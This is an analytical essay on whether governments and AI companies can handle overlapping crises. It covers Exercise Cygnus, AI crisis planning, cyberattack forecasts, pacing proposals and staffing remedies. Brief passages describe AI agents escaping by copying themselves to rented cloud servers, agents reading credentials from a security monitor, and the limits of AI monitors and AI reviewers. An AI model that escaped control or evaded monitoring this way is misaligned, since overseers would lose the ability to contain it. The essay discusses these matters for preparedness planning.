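Exercise Cygnus tested Britain's readiness for an influenza pandemic. Over three days in October 2016, 950 people from central and local government, the health service, prisons and emergency planning bodies responded to an invented outbreak. *What was Exercise Cygnus and what did it find?* (Pegg, 2020) describes a worst-case scenario in which the virus affected up to half the population and caused up to 400,000 excess deaths. The official report, Public Health England's *Annex B* (2020), classes Cygnus as a command post exercise, meaning staff practised decisions and communication without moving any patients.

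The report on Exercise Cygnus concluded that Britain's preparations were "not currently sufficient to cope with the extreme demands of a severe pandemic". *Annex A about Exercise Cygnus*, the health department's summary, lists as one of the four main lessons that services would need the capacity to expand to meet demand. An exercise can therefore reveal a shortage of surge capacity before a real emergency.

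Before Brexit planning delayed the follow-up to Cygnus, the response to Ebola had interrupted preparations for the exercise itself, which began in 2014 and resumed only in December 2015, according to an official report that the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023) released.

The government's account is more favourable. Parallel Parliament's *Tuesday 20th October 2020* (2020) reproduces a ministerial statement that the government had accepted all of the exercise's 22 recommendations and acted on each. One result was a draft Pandemic Influenza Bill, which officials could quickly adapt for COVID-19. The bill may have been ready when the care home plan wasn't because a few lawyers can draft a bill, whereas preparing care homes needs the cooperation of thousands of separate organisations.

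"Acted on" may also overstate what was done. A government analysis published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023) matched the 22 lessons to the work of two pandemic programmes and to departments' ordinary business. According to the analysis, the lessons informed one programme's list of tasks but did not correspond to it one for one. A lesson could therefore count as acted on because an existing project touched on it, even if nobody had fixed the problem.

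*Lloyd*, Peters's article in a local government magazine, reports evidence to the inquiry that Whitehall also withheld the lessons from local government, although local officials had taken part. Councils could not fix gaps they had not been told about, however many staff they had. The inquiry now wants governments to publish an exercise's findings within three months and an action plan within six, according to Civil Service World's *Covid Inquiry calls for 'fundamental reform' to civil emergency planning*.

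Cygnus rehearsed a single emergency over three days, without a simultaneous bank failure or cyberattack. It could therefore show that hospitals would run out of capacity, but not whether ministers would have enough attention for several crises at once. According to the ministerial statement, it was not designed to consider other pandemics or how to prevent a virus from spreading widely.

### Games about AI

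The best-documented game about AI crises is Intelligence Rising, in which players act as governments and AI companies and make decisions as the technology advances. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on facilitators' experience of 43 games over four years. In these games, races between players were destabilising, cooperation was crucial but hard to sustain, and unexpected crises could dramatically change the course of play.

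That last pattern is relevant to overload, but the facilitators did not randomly assign some groups to face one crisis and others to face three, so nobody can tell from their account whether several crises led to worse decisions. Players may also neglect safety because a game compresses years into hours, or because they find racing more fun, and neither reason would apply to real executives.

Organisers could run a proper test fairly cheaply. In a quiet turn, half the groups would decide whether to release a dangerous model. The other half would make the same decision while handling a bank outage and a strike. A small experiment could detect only a large difference, and players would know they were being tested. It would still be more informative than many games in which everyone faces the same events.

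### Risks below the cut-off

Cygnus rehearsed influenza partly because it topped Britain's risk register, as it did from 2008 to 2020. The register draws on the National Security Risk Assessment, in which officials rank dangers by likelihood and impact. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) report in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* that the assessment leaves out emerging risks more than two years away and risks with a likelihood below 1 in 100,000 a year. The register treats AI as a chronic problem that makes other risks worse, rather than as a possible source of sudden emergencies.

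The time limit could exclude a danger that grows gradually over three years and then arrives suddenly. The likelihood floor has a less obvious effect on overlapping crises. Suppose a register lists 50 independent risks, each with a 1 in 200 chance of happening in a given year and each lasting a month. The annual probability that any particular two will overlap is about

(1/200) × (1/200) × (2/12) = 1/240,000,

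which is below the floor. But 50 risks make 1,225 pairs, so the probability that some pair will overlap is about 1,225/240,000, or 1 in 196. That is roughly as likely as any single risk on the list. An assessor who checked each pair against the floor would discard all of them and conclude, wrongly, that overlap could be ignored.

These numbers are invented, and officials may allow for combinations in other ways. The more realistic danger is a pair of risks that aren't independent. Mengesha and colleagues mention an official review that advised the government to prepare for a wider range of scenarios and pay closer attention to how risks depend on one another.

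### Rating a government's abilities

Mengesha and colleagues propose a way to prepare for AI crises without predicting which one will come. They ask what a government would need to be able to do in each of many possible crises, then look for abilities that are useful in most of them. If an unreleased frontier model copied itself to rented cloud computers, for example, someone would have to detect it, some agency would have to take charge, and officials would need the legal power to make cloud companies shut it down. The team calls these abilities capabilities and defines each as an action applied to a target, such as cutting off a model's deployment.

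1. **Choosing scenarios.** The team considered four kinds of crisis: loss of control of an AI system, concentration of power, AI-enabled biological attacks and AI-enabled cyberattacks. For each kind it chose three features with two possible values. For cyberattacks, these were whether someone intended the harm, whether a few people or many had the technology, and whether AI acted without human approval. Three features give 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 combinations, and the team looked for a scenario to fit each.
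2. **Listing capabilities.** It drew up 65, adapting earlier lists of ways to govern AI and respond to incidents.
3. **Rating each capability in each scenario.** It asked the five questions in the table below.
4. **Applying a rule.** A government with a particular goal can then search the ratings for the capabilities that serve it best.

| Criterion | Question | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Applicable | Does the scenario create a need for the capability? | Yes or no |
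| Deployable | Could a competent government improvise it in time? | Yes or no |
| Necessary | Would the response fail without it? | Yes or no |
| Effectiveness | How much would it change the outcome? | 1 to 3 |
| Externalities | How much harm would using it cause? | 1 to 3 |

The team chose scenarios for variety instead of likelihood, and took the more severe one when several fitted the same combination. A less varied set can skew the results towards one threat, as happened in the 2000s, when American federal planners used a list of 15 emergencies to decide what the country needed and 12 of them involved terrorism.

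The simplest rule in the final step looks for measures that would help in many futures and seldom backfire. A capability's score under this rule is

the number of scenarios in which it is applicable, its effectiveness is at least 2, and its externalities are at most 2.

Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries scored best under nearly every scoring rule the team tried. When the team counted only capabilities that could stop a crisis outright, mobilising institutions fell to 4 percent of scenarios, while cutting off a model's deployment rose to 32 percent. Coordination therefore helps in almost all scenarios but is rarely enough to stop a crisis by itself.

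In some loss-of-control scenarios, 12 of the 13 capabilities that the team rated were indispensable, so the response would fail if any one of them was missing. Across the whole pilot, all but one of the 13 had to be prepared in advance. The gap between what the scenarios required and what a government could improvise was 62 percent for loss of control and 57 percent for concentration of power, but 38 percent for biological attacks and 36 percent for cyberattacks, where existing agencies could do some of the work.

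If a response fails whenever any one of the 12 indispensable capabilities is missing, small losses add up. Suppose each capability has a 95 percent chance of being available, independently of the others. All 12 would then be available 54 percent of the time (0.95¹²). If a second crisis reduced each chance to 90 percent, that figure would drop to 28 percent. In practice, capabilities tend to fail together, because one absent minister can hold up several. All 12 are therefore more likely to be available than this calculation suggests, but a minister busy with another crisis could also block most of them at once.

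### How preliminary the ratings are

The pilot demonstrates a method, and Mengesha and colleagues say they are not strongly committed to its results. They did the ratings themselves, covering 13 of the 65 capabilities, each at most twice. Rating all 65 in 28 scenarios with several raters would take thousands of judgements. They also tried having a language model do the rating, but warn that someone would have to check its ratings against those of experts before anyone relied on them.

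The definition of "necessary" also makes long chains more likely. A capability counts as necessary if the response would fail without it or without other measures that depend on it, so one essential action can make all its prerequisites essential too. A government with 11 of 12 capabilities might still limit the damage, even if it couldn't end the crisis. The team's count may also be higher than a typical loss of control would require, because the team preferred severe scenarios.

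The raters assumed that governments were neither overloaded nor unwilling to act. To judge whether a capability could be improvised, they imagined a government with the general abilities of a competent state. To judge when it would be used, they asked when a government acting in good faith would know it was needed and agree to use it. But an official who is asleep after three days of another emergency would not know the capability was needed, and one who fears the president's reaction might not agree to use it. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that they map only what crises demand, and that measuring which capabilities governments have would take a separate audit.

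The team rated one scenario at a time, so the pilot provides only indirect evidence about two crises at once. If a loss of control needs 12 of the 13 capabilities, any other scenario can need at most one capability that the loss of control does not. A cyberattack that needed eight, for example, would share at least seven. Responses to two simultaneous crises would therefore compete for the broadly useful capabilities that a government should buy first.

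Two crises can require the same capability without requiring the same people. Separate teams of investigators can trace two different attacks, but mobilising institutions for either crisis probably requires the same cabinet members. A useful next step would be to identify which capabilities depend on a few named offices, then rate pairs of scenarios on those capabilities alone.

AI companies' if-then commitments (promises to act once a model reaches a stated threshold) also generally treat biological weapons, cyberattacks and other hazards one by one. Mengesha points out that these policies have no explicit triggers for scenarios that combine hazards, such as a cyberattack that disables the safety systems of a laboratory handling viruses. A company's specialists could each be well prepared without anyone having agreed in advance who should take charge in such a scenario.

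Mengesha and colleagues also provide evidence that crises build capacity. They cite a study by Chatham House, a British research institute, which found that the networks of people who handled the 2008 financial crisis, the WannaCry attack and COVID-19 formed during those crises and not before. This suggests institutions can adapt, but it also means that the people responding to an unfamiliar crisis start out as strangers. If a second crisis arrived in the same week, its responders would have no network either.

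### Forecasts of single risks

*Behind the Curtain — AI 2027* (VandeHei and Allen, 22 November 2026) reports on conversations with more than 50 leaders in government, AI, business and cybersecurity. All of them, from enthusiasts for rapid AI progress to its harshest critics, reportedly expected constant and highly disruptive cyberattacks over the next 18 months. The best case anyone described was regular outages, such as a day without bank access or flights.

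The agreement deserves some weight because these people disagree about so much else. But the column doesn't list who was consulted, and it reports no common question and no probabilities. The leaders may also have relied on the same few briefings, and some have a commercial interest. Horacio Rozanski, the only executive the column quotes at length on the coming attacks, runs Booz Allen Hamilton, which sells cybersecurity services.

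The column also repeats an estimate from the hedge fund Bridgewater Associates. In the original, *Current Efforts Aren’t Enough to Slow the AI Cyber Virus*, dated 13 November, Attar and Habib (2026) write that Bridgewater is managing money on the basis of a one-in-three chance of an "economically destabilizing attack" within a year.

Their case rests on a race between attackers and defenders. Defenders have to repair every serious flaw because an attacker needs only one. Publishing a repair to open-source software also reveals the flaw, and attackers can use AI to exploit it before everyone has installed the repair. The average time from disclosure to exploitation has fallen from a month to 11 days, according to Attar and Habib. The number of flaws exploited before a repair existed has roughly doubled since the release of the first open-source models that were truly capable of hacking.

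These trends make a serious attack more likely, but they don't show that the probability is one in three. Attar and Habib don't explain in their summary how they reached that number or how much damage would count as destabilising. Without a definition, the forecast will be hard to score, because people could disagree about whether a damaging attack in 2027 fulfilled it. If insurance is cheap, an investor can also sensibly prepare for a disaster that it considers less likely than it says. But a fund that exaggerates the danger loses money on unnecessary precautions, which gives it a reason to be careful that a commentator lacks.

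### From single risks to overlap

Forecasts like Bridgewater's bear mainly on the first step of the overload hypothesis, that crises will become more frequent. They provide little evidence about whether crises will overlap. If the chance of a stock market crash in the next year were one in four (an invented figure), that and Bridgewater's one in three for a destabilising attack would be consistent with the two crises tending to happen together or separately.

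| How the two events are related | Both happen within the year | Both are under way at once |
|---|---|---|
| They are independent | 8% | 2.5% |
| Half of attacks set off a crash at once | 17% | 17% |
| An attack always prompts a rescue that prevents a crash | 0% | 0% |

The independent case assumes that each event lasts two months and starts at a random time in the year. If both events happen, they overlap 31 percent of the time, so an 8 percent chance of both happening becomes a 2.5 percent chance of overlap. The forecasts of the single risks are the same in every row, so a reader who knew both risks exactly still couldn't tell whether overlap was impossible or nearly seven times as likely as in the independent case.

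Published warnings tend to list risks and then assert that they are linked. In *Chain-reaction chaos threatens to unleash new risks on the world*, VandeHei (2026) describes cyberattacks and a partial collapse of the AI investment boom, and argues that one shock will set off others. People at leading AI companies told him that the chance of a bigger cyberattack in the coming months was well above 50 percent, but he doesn't estimate how often one shock would cause another. He contrasts this with the "single-shot" crisis of 2008, although that crisis hit two mortgage companies, an investment bank, an insurer and the money-market funds within two weeks.

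Links between crises are plausible. The International Monetary Fund warned of three possible shocks: a fall in the value of AI companies, a rise in government borrowing costs, and a major cyberattack on essential services or banks. TechRadar's *Lack of promised profit could tank the global economy* reports the fund's review of 14 deals since 2023 in which technology companies invested in or lent to one another. They exchanged about $300 billion in shares and $650 billion in debt for $1.4 trillion in promised future revenue. If one of these companies failed, the others would lose both an investment and a customer.

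Shared software could have a similar effect. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that essential institutions may fail together if they rely on the same AI models or infrastructure, but don't estimate how strong this link is. The November outages give little sign of such a link, since Microsoft, the FAA and Chase each failed for a separate reason.

To address overload, forecasters would also have to estimate how likely an institution is to make a late decision if it faces two emergencies, compared with one or none. For example, they could estimate the chance that a government body will finish testing a particular model before its release, first assuming that a major cyberattack occurs that month and then assuming that none does. The estimates would only be opinions, but the difference between them would measure how much overload the forecasters expect.

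VandeHei and Allen report one current fact that bears more directly on the overload hypothesis than their forecasts do. The White House's Super Intelligence Force, which President Trump created in the autumn to deal with advanced AI, was appraising near-daily reports of possible breaches while trying to understand the growing cyber risk. If the same few people also advise on frontier models, the breaches are already taking attention from that work. VandeHei and Allen don't say how many staff the force has or name any decision it postponed. They also write that government and business systems would have too many weaknesses to secure reliably even if the government were full of experts. In that case, more staff would shorten the queue of reports, but somebody would still have to choose which breaches the force could ignore.

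## Remedies and the evidence for them

An institution can relieve overload by facing fewer emergencies, by spending less time on each one, or by adding people and tools. Nobody has run a controlled trial of any of these on decisions about frontier AI, so the evidence comes from the queueing formulas, other kinds of emergency and a few months of experience in 2026. None of these remedies helps much where officials have time to act but lack the will or the legal power.

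### Slowing the arrival of crises

In July 2026, days after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop "technical and governance tools" for controlling the pace of automated AI development. The signatories wrote that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and that the means of slowing down together don't exist yet. Gold (2026), in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the idea. That title overstates the request, since the signatories wanted the means to slow development later.

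The signatories also disagreed about the value of deliberate pacing. Danny Sawyer of Google considers it extremely difficult and possibly more harmful than helpful, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. He signed because he thought a planned approach would be better than a panicked response to a crisis.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei (2026) called for a slowdown in which companies would keep training models but take enough time to make each one safe, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. He proposed that evaluators work inside each company, that companies in democratic countries agree on standards and speed limits, and that agreements be sought with authoritarian governments. He thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers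 much about deception or loss of control, but he now believes an extra year or two of alignment research could greatly reduce the danger.

The earlier formulas give a rough estimate of how much pacing would help. The government with six ordinary crises a year and three longer ones caused by AI had three or more under way 32 percent of the time. If pacing halved the number of AI crises, that share would fall to 19 percent. Pacing could also lengthen the window for AI-assisted alignment research. With 20 qualified reviewers, an extra year would provide 1,040 researcher-weeks, more than twice the number lost to ten crises in the earlier example.

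Those gains depend on slowing the right things. Slower progress at the frontier would not have prevented the November hacks, since many of the hackers used AI tools already in circulation, or the grounding of flights, which a faulty router caused. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceXAI also develops frontier models, endorsed Amodei's call but said research was unlikely to slow, although companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding them would not have stopped the attack on Hugging Face, which began in an internal test that included an unreleased model.

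Pacing would also create work for people who are already short of time. Amodei acknowledges that some forms of coordination between companies are legally difficult and need government support, so senior officials and executives would have to negotiate them. Even placing evaluators inside companies has proved awkward. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that companies have not given these evaluators the full employee-like access they promised, in order to protect their intellectual property.

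### The case against a slowdown

President Trump opposes a slowdown mainly because he thinks China would benefit. He told reporters that "whoever wins AI, wins", and he called the companies' concerns a hoax, according to The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*. In The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei also argues that a slowdown must not let Beijing overtake the United States and its allies, and he supports limits on chip exports for that reason. Mowshowitz thinks the American lead is large enough to allow more caution. There is little sign that Beijing would join a slowdown soon. China's foreign ministry criticised "fearmongering" about AI, although the Chinese and American governments have since agreed to set up a hotline for reporting incidents.

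Trump also says that the government already has "tremendous criminal and regulatory power" over AI companies, as NDTV Profit's *'Traitors, Beware'* reports. If he is right, the government has the authority to act but lacks the will. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta objects to a new authority too, and reportedly told Trump in a private call that a national AI regulator was a flawed idea, according to Ramzanali and Lenhart.

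David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, argues that companies worried about their unreleased models can slow down without anyone's permission. He suspects the leading companies want rules that would hold back newer rivals, and points out that they could face large lawsuits if their products enabled a damaging attack. Anthropic's six-week delay shows that a company can slow down alone. But Amodei wants an extra year or two, roughly nine to seventeen times as long, and a company that waited that long alone could lose its customers to rivals.

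More staff in Washington would not settle these disagreements. In November, Amodei proposed legislation with speed limits to prevent AI systems from fully designing their own successors. Congress would have to pass it during the same rapid progress that makes him think it necessary. Earlier that year, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he had compared political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello.

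### Deciding in advance

Officials need less time to handle a crisis if they have already agreed on what to do. In the queueing formulas, halving the time leaders spend on each crisis helps as much as halving the number of crises. Preparing in advance also lets officials think when they are less busy. Dawn Song, a computer security researcher who signed the July statement, wrote that capabilities cannot be reliably built during a crisis, according to The Indian Express's *OpenAI, Google, Meta staff sign letter calling for mechanisms*.

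AI companies' if-then commitments do some of this work, but each covers only what one company will do. Mengesha calls the result a coordination gap, because in a crisis the companies, cloud providers and agencies would be having their most important conversations for the first time. He proposes a public registry of response plans:

1. An independent panel writes a set of crisis scenarios.
2. AI developers, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies each file a plan. It states what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they have set aside.
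3. Registry staff compare the plans and look for gaps and duplication.
4. After drills and real incidents, the panel revises the scenarios.

Suppose a model has copied itself to rented computers. The developer plans to ask the cloud provider to shut them down, the provider plans to wait for a court order, and the responsible agency assumes that the other two will handle it. Someone who read the three plans together beforehand would notice the problem in an afternoon, but noticing it during an emergency might take days.

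The registry could also reveal overload before it happens. If the plans for a bank failure, a cyberattack and an escaped AI model all put the same cabinet secretary in charge, registry staff could ask who would stand in for her if two of these crises happened at once. Mengesha doesn't propose this check, but it would need only the plans.

Mengesha takes his precedents from other fields. International health rules require governments to report certain outbreaks within set time limits, and nuclear regulators share a scale for rating how serious an accident is. These examples show that governments will accept such arrangements, though Mengesha concedes that countries are less able to carry out the health rules than their formal commitments imply. Britain's draft Pandemic Influenza Bill is better evidence that preparation saves time, because officials could adapt it when COVID-19 arrived. FEMA's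 plans for Puerto Rico are a warning, since they assumed that at least one supply base in Puerto Rico or the U.S. Virgin Islands would survive.

In a column for The Progressive, a university student calls on Congress to prepare emergency legislation for AI too, including the authority to shut down a dangerous system as soon as a crisis begins. The student points out that California requires companies to report AI catastrophes within 15 days but gives no government body the power to act on the reports. Mengesha and colleagues see the same problem in the reporting laws of the EU and New York. These laws rely on whoever receives the report being able to find the cause, contain the system and repair the damage.

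### Anthropic's abandoned pledge

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy provides a test of whether advance promises hold. The company had pledged to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. According to Mengesha and colleagues, it dropped the pledge in February 2026 in the policy's third version, which makes any slowdown conditional on verifiable measures by rivals. They see this as an example of commercial pressure overcoming voluntary restraint.

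The change came months before the summer's breaches, so overload is an unlikely explanation. A promise can spare leaders a difficult decision in an emergency only if it is still in place when the emergency comes, and this one didn't last through a comparatively calm winter.

A company's promise to slow down once its rivals verifiably do is still reasonable, because a company that stops alone may let a less careful rival take the lead. But if two companies make this promise to each other, both can keep it indefinitely without slowing down. For the promises to have any effect, one company has to slow down first and someone has to be able to check that it has. The outside evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI have given access could eventually do this checking.

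Mengesha suggests that companies could post a bond, which they would lose if a model crossed their own threshold and they failed to act as promised. The bond would work only if its value multiplied by the chance of being caught exceeded the cost of keeping the promise. If a pause would cost a company $500 million and it had an even chance of escaping detection, the bond would have to be more than $1 billion. Someone would also have to rule on whether the model had crossed the threshold, and Anthropic gave two different answers to that question in two days.

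Mengesha lists other ways the registry could fail. Companies may file detailed plans that they lack the staff or intention to carry out. Officials may treat a filed plan as sufficient preparation, and companies may press the panel to leave out awkward scenarios. He thinks an imperfect registry now would be better than a perfect one later, partly because the participants would learn from running it. Regular drills would expose some empty plans, but a drill can't show whether a company would actually give up revenue.

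### Holding reserves

A reserve is a group of people who normally do other work but can move to an emergency at short notice. FEMA borrowed thousands of federal employees in 2017, and Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers within weeks of the summer's breaches. Reserves of specialists are harder to find, because a day's training can prepare a newcomer to hand out supplies but not to judge whether an AI system is hiding its objectives.

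Agencies can handle more cases with the same number of specialists by pooling them. Suppose three agencies each have two investigators for AI incidents, need one on average, and turn away any case that arrives when no investigator is free. By Erlang's formula, each agency would turn away 20 percent of its cases. If the agencies shared all six investigators, they would turn away 5 percent.

The gain from pooling staff depends on the agencies being busy at different times. If one event doubled the demand at all three, the separate teams would turn away 40 percent of cases and the shared pool 26 percent. American states lend each other staff after disasters under a compact that Congress approved in 1996. The compact works well partly because a hurricane seldom hits the whole country, but a software flaw can affect every state on the same day. In the autumn of 2026, the private security firms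 that might have helped one another were mostly busy at the same time.

Reserves also have to exist before they are needed. In the earlier example of a three-month burst, enough extra staff from the first day would have prevented any backlog. If the same people arrived after six months, they would clear what remained in one month instead of three, but this would not help the cases already decided late. Federal hiring takes at least six months for many cybersecurity jobs, and CISA's candidates also had to wait for security clearance. Governments could shorten the wait by giving outside specialists clearance in advance and rehearsing with them, although the specialists would need regular practice to keep up their skills.

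Mengesha explains that institutions keep too little standby capacity because whoever pays for it shares the benefits with everyone else. Suppose a reserve team costs £4 million a year and saves five companies £2 million each. No company would pay for the team alone, but if they split the cost, each would pay £800,000 to save £2 million. Each would do best if the other four paid, so a regulator may have to require contributions.

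A reserve of staff can disappear between emergencies even when everyone wants it, because idle staff look like waste in a budget. Agencies that lend people also need spare staff, as FEMA's shrinking pool of volunteers showed.

### Regulatory debt

The "regulatory debt" that Ramzanali and Lenhart describe is named after "technical debt", a phrase the programmer Ward Cunningham coined in 1992 to explain to his boss why the team spent so much time reworking code it had already written. Shortcuts let a team deliver sooner, but each later feature takes more work to add, until the programmers must stop and rebuild the underlying code.

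Ramzanali and Lenhart's main example is privacy. In 1973 a government committee proposed general rules for personal records, such as a ban on secret databases and a right to correct mistakes. Congress applied such rules to federal agencies in 1974 but not to private companies. It later passed laws for particular kinds of data, including a 1988 law on video rentals, passed after a reporter obtained a Supreme Court nominee's rental history. From the mid-1990s the FTC tried to fill the gaps using its general power over unfair business practices.

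The debt adds to overload when senior officials have to settle matters that a law would have settled. The negotiations over Anthropic's and OpenAI's models in June occupied the White House and the Commerce Department and produced no rule for the next model. If each negotiation takes ten senior officials two weeks, six releases a year would take 120 official-weeks, more than two people working all year. A statute would also take time to write, but Congress would write it only once, apart from amendments.

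An old law can also be the quickest remedy. In 2008 the Treasury guaranteed money-market funds within days by using a 1934 fund meant to stabilise the dollar. Ramzanali and Lenhart argue most convincingly against using such measures habitually. They concede that any one approach to AI may be better than doing nothing.

A software team can stop adding features for a month to rebuild its code, but a government can't postpone the next breach while it redesigns its institutions. The Dodd-Frank Act came nearly two years after Lehman's collapse, once markets had calmed. If AI incidents never pause for that long, Congress may keep choosing quick fixes even when its members agree that these fixes make later work harder.

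### A separate agency

Congress could create an agency with its own experts and legal powers, as Ramzanali and Lenhart recommend. The industry could instead regulate itself, which would be cheaper. Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, has proposed a body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American stockbrokers. Ramzanali and Lenhart reply that FINRA works only because the Securities and Exchange Commission supervises it and nearly a century of securities law supports it. An AI version without either would be weaker, and it could not make companies that refused to join submit their models for testing.

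The priority formulas suggest that such an agency should also stay out of emergency work. The table compares two ways of organising the team that spends 70 percent of its capacity on urgent cases and 20 percent on deliberate ones such as safety evaluations. In the second, a quarter of the staff form a separate office that does only deliberate work. Times run from a case's arrival to its completion, in units of the time the whole team would need for an average case.

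| Urgent work as a share of the whole team's capacity | Shared team: urgent | Shared team: deliberate | Separate offices: urgent | Separate offices: deliberate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 4 | 31 | 20 | 20 |
| 75% | 4.8 | 77 | No limit | 20 |

Separating evaluations from emergency work protects them completely from a rise in emergencies. But urgent cases wait five times as long at first, and their wait then grows without limit. The new office therefore needs additional staff. Taking experts from CISA or an existing testing institute would only move the shortage there.

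During an emergency, a minister would also be tempted to borrow the evaluators. Britain similarly moved pandemic planners to Brexit work, and the harm did not show until the pandemic. A law could forbid such transfers, though the ban on reducing FEMA's capabilities did not prevent the cuts of 2025. An agency with no part in emergencies could also lose touch with how AI systems fail in practice, so it would need prompt access to incident records.

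Even a well-staffed agency would help little with decisions that need White House approval. If the White House insisted on approving every order to block a model, each order would have to wait for the same few people who were handling the bank failure and the cyberattack. The agency's head would need the legal power to decide alone, and the job would have to be filled. FEMA and CISA both spent 2026 without a Senate-confirmed leader.

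### AI as extra capacity

Institutions can add capacity much faster with AI systems than by recruiting. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how the company is handing a growing share of AI development to AI systems, which speeds up its work. Governments also use AI for planning. According to MeriTalk, Victoria Pillitteri of the National Institute of Standards and Technology told the November conference that AI helps officials model how to keep essential services running if the power grid fails.

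Someone still has to decide whether each of these outputs is right. The training methods that Chen and colleagues' AI agents devised could be judged largely by benchmarks, but CISA's testers had no benchmarks for judging the AI attack that they could not explain.

A few baffling results can cancel most of the benefit of having AI do studies. Suppose 20 experts work a total of 800 hours a week. If a study takes 40 hours by hand, they complete 20 a week. If AI does the studies and an expert needs only 8 hours to check each one, they could get through 100. But suppose some results baffle the first reviewer, and each takes three people two full weeks, or 240 hours, to understand.

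| Share of results that baffle reviewers | Average checking time per study | Studies completed a week |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8 hours | 100 |
| One in ten | 31 hours | 26 |
| One in five | 54 hours | 15 |

At one in five, the team would do better without AI. It could regain most of its speed by setting the puzzles aside, but those results are the most likely to reveal an ability nobody knew about. Karas's team at CISA faced this choice when it had to decide how many resources to put into its unexplained result.

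Checking a sample takes less time than checking everything, and sometimes it is enough. Mengesha and colleagues found that expert time was the bottleneck in rating government capabilities, since rating 65 capabilities in each of 28 scenarios means 1,820 combinations. With three raters for each, that is 5,460 sets of ratings. If a language model did the rating and experts checked a tenth of it, the experts would need to produce only 546 sets. That would be enough if the model's mistakes in the sample were typical of its mistakes elsewhere.

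That condition fails when dangers are rare. Suppose one in every 1,000 of the 100,000 flags that Anthropic's monitors raise each week is serious. A random sample of 50 would include at least one of the 100 serious flags in only about 5 percent of weeks. Anthropic's software filters choose what people read and should do much better than chance, but the reviewers then depend on the filters to recognise a kind of misbehaviour that may never have occurred before.

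Developers could use AI to check AI, which removes the queue for review but may let errors through. If one AI reviewer misses 10 percent of faults and a second misses faults independently at the same rate, only 1 percent get past both. If the second misses half of the faults that the first one missed, because the two had similar training, 5 percent get past both. Bowkis and colleagues worry about this kind of shared error in alignment research, where there may be no outside answer to check against.

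AI help may also be least available in an AI emergency. During the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents could read credentials from one of the company's security monitoring tools. If a company's AI reviewers ran on the same model as the escaped agents, it would have to decide whether to trust the reviewers before using them, and the people able to judge that would already be handling the incident.
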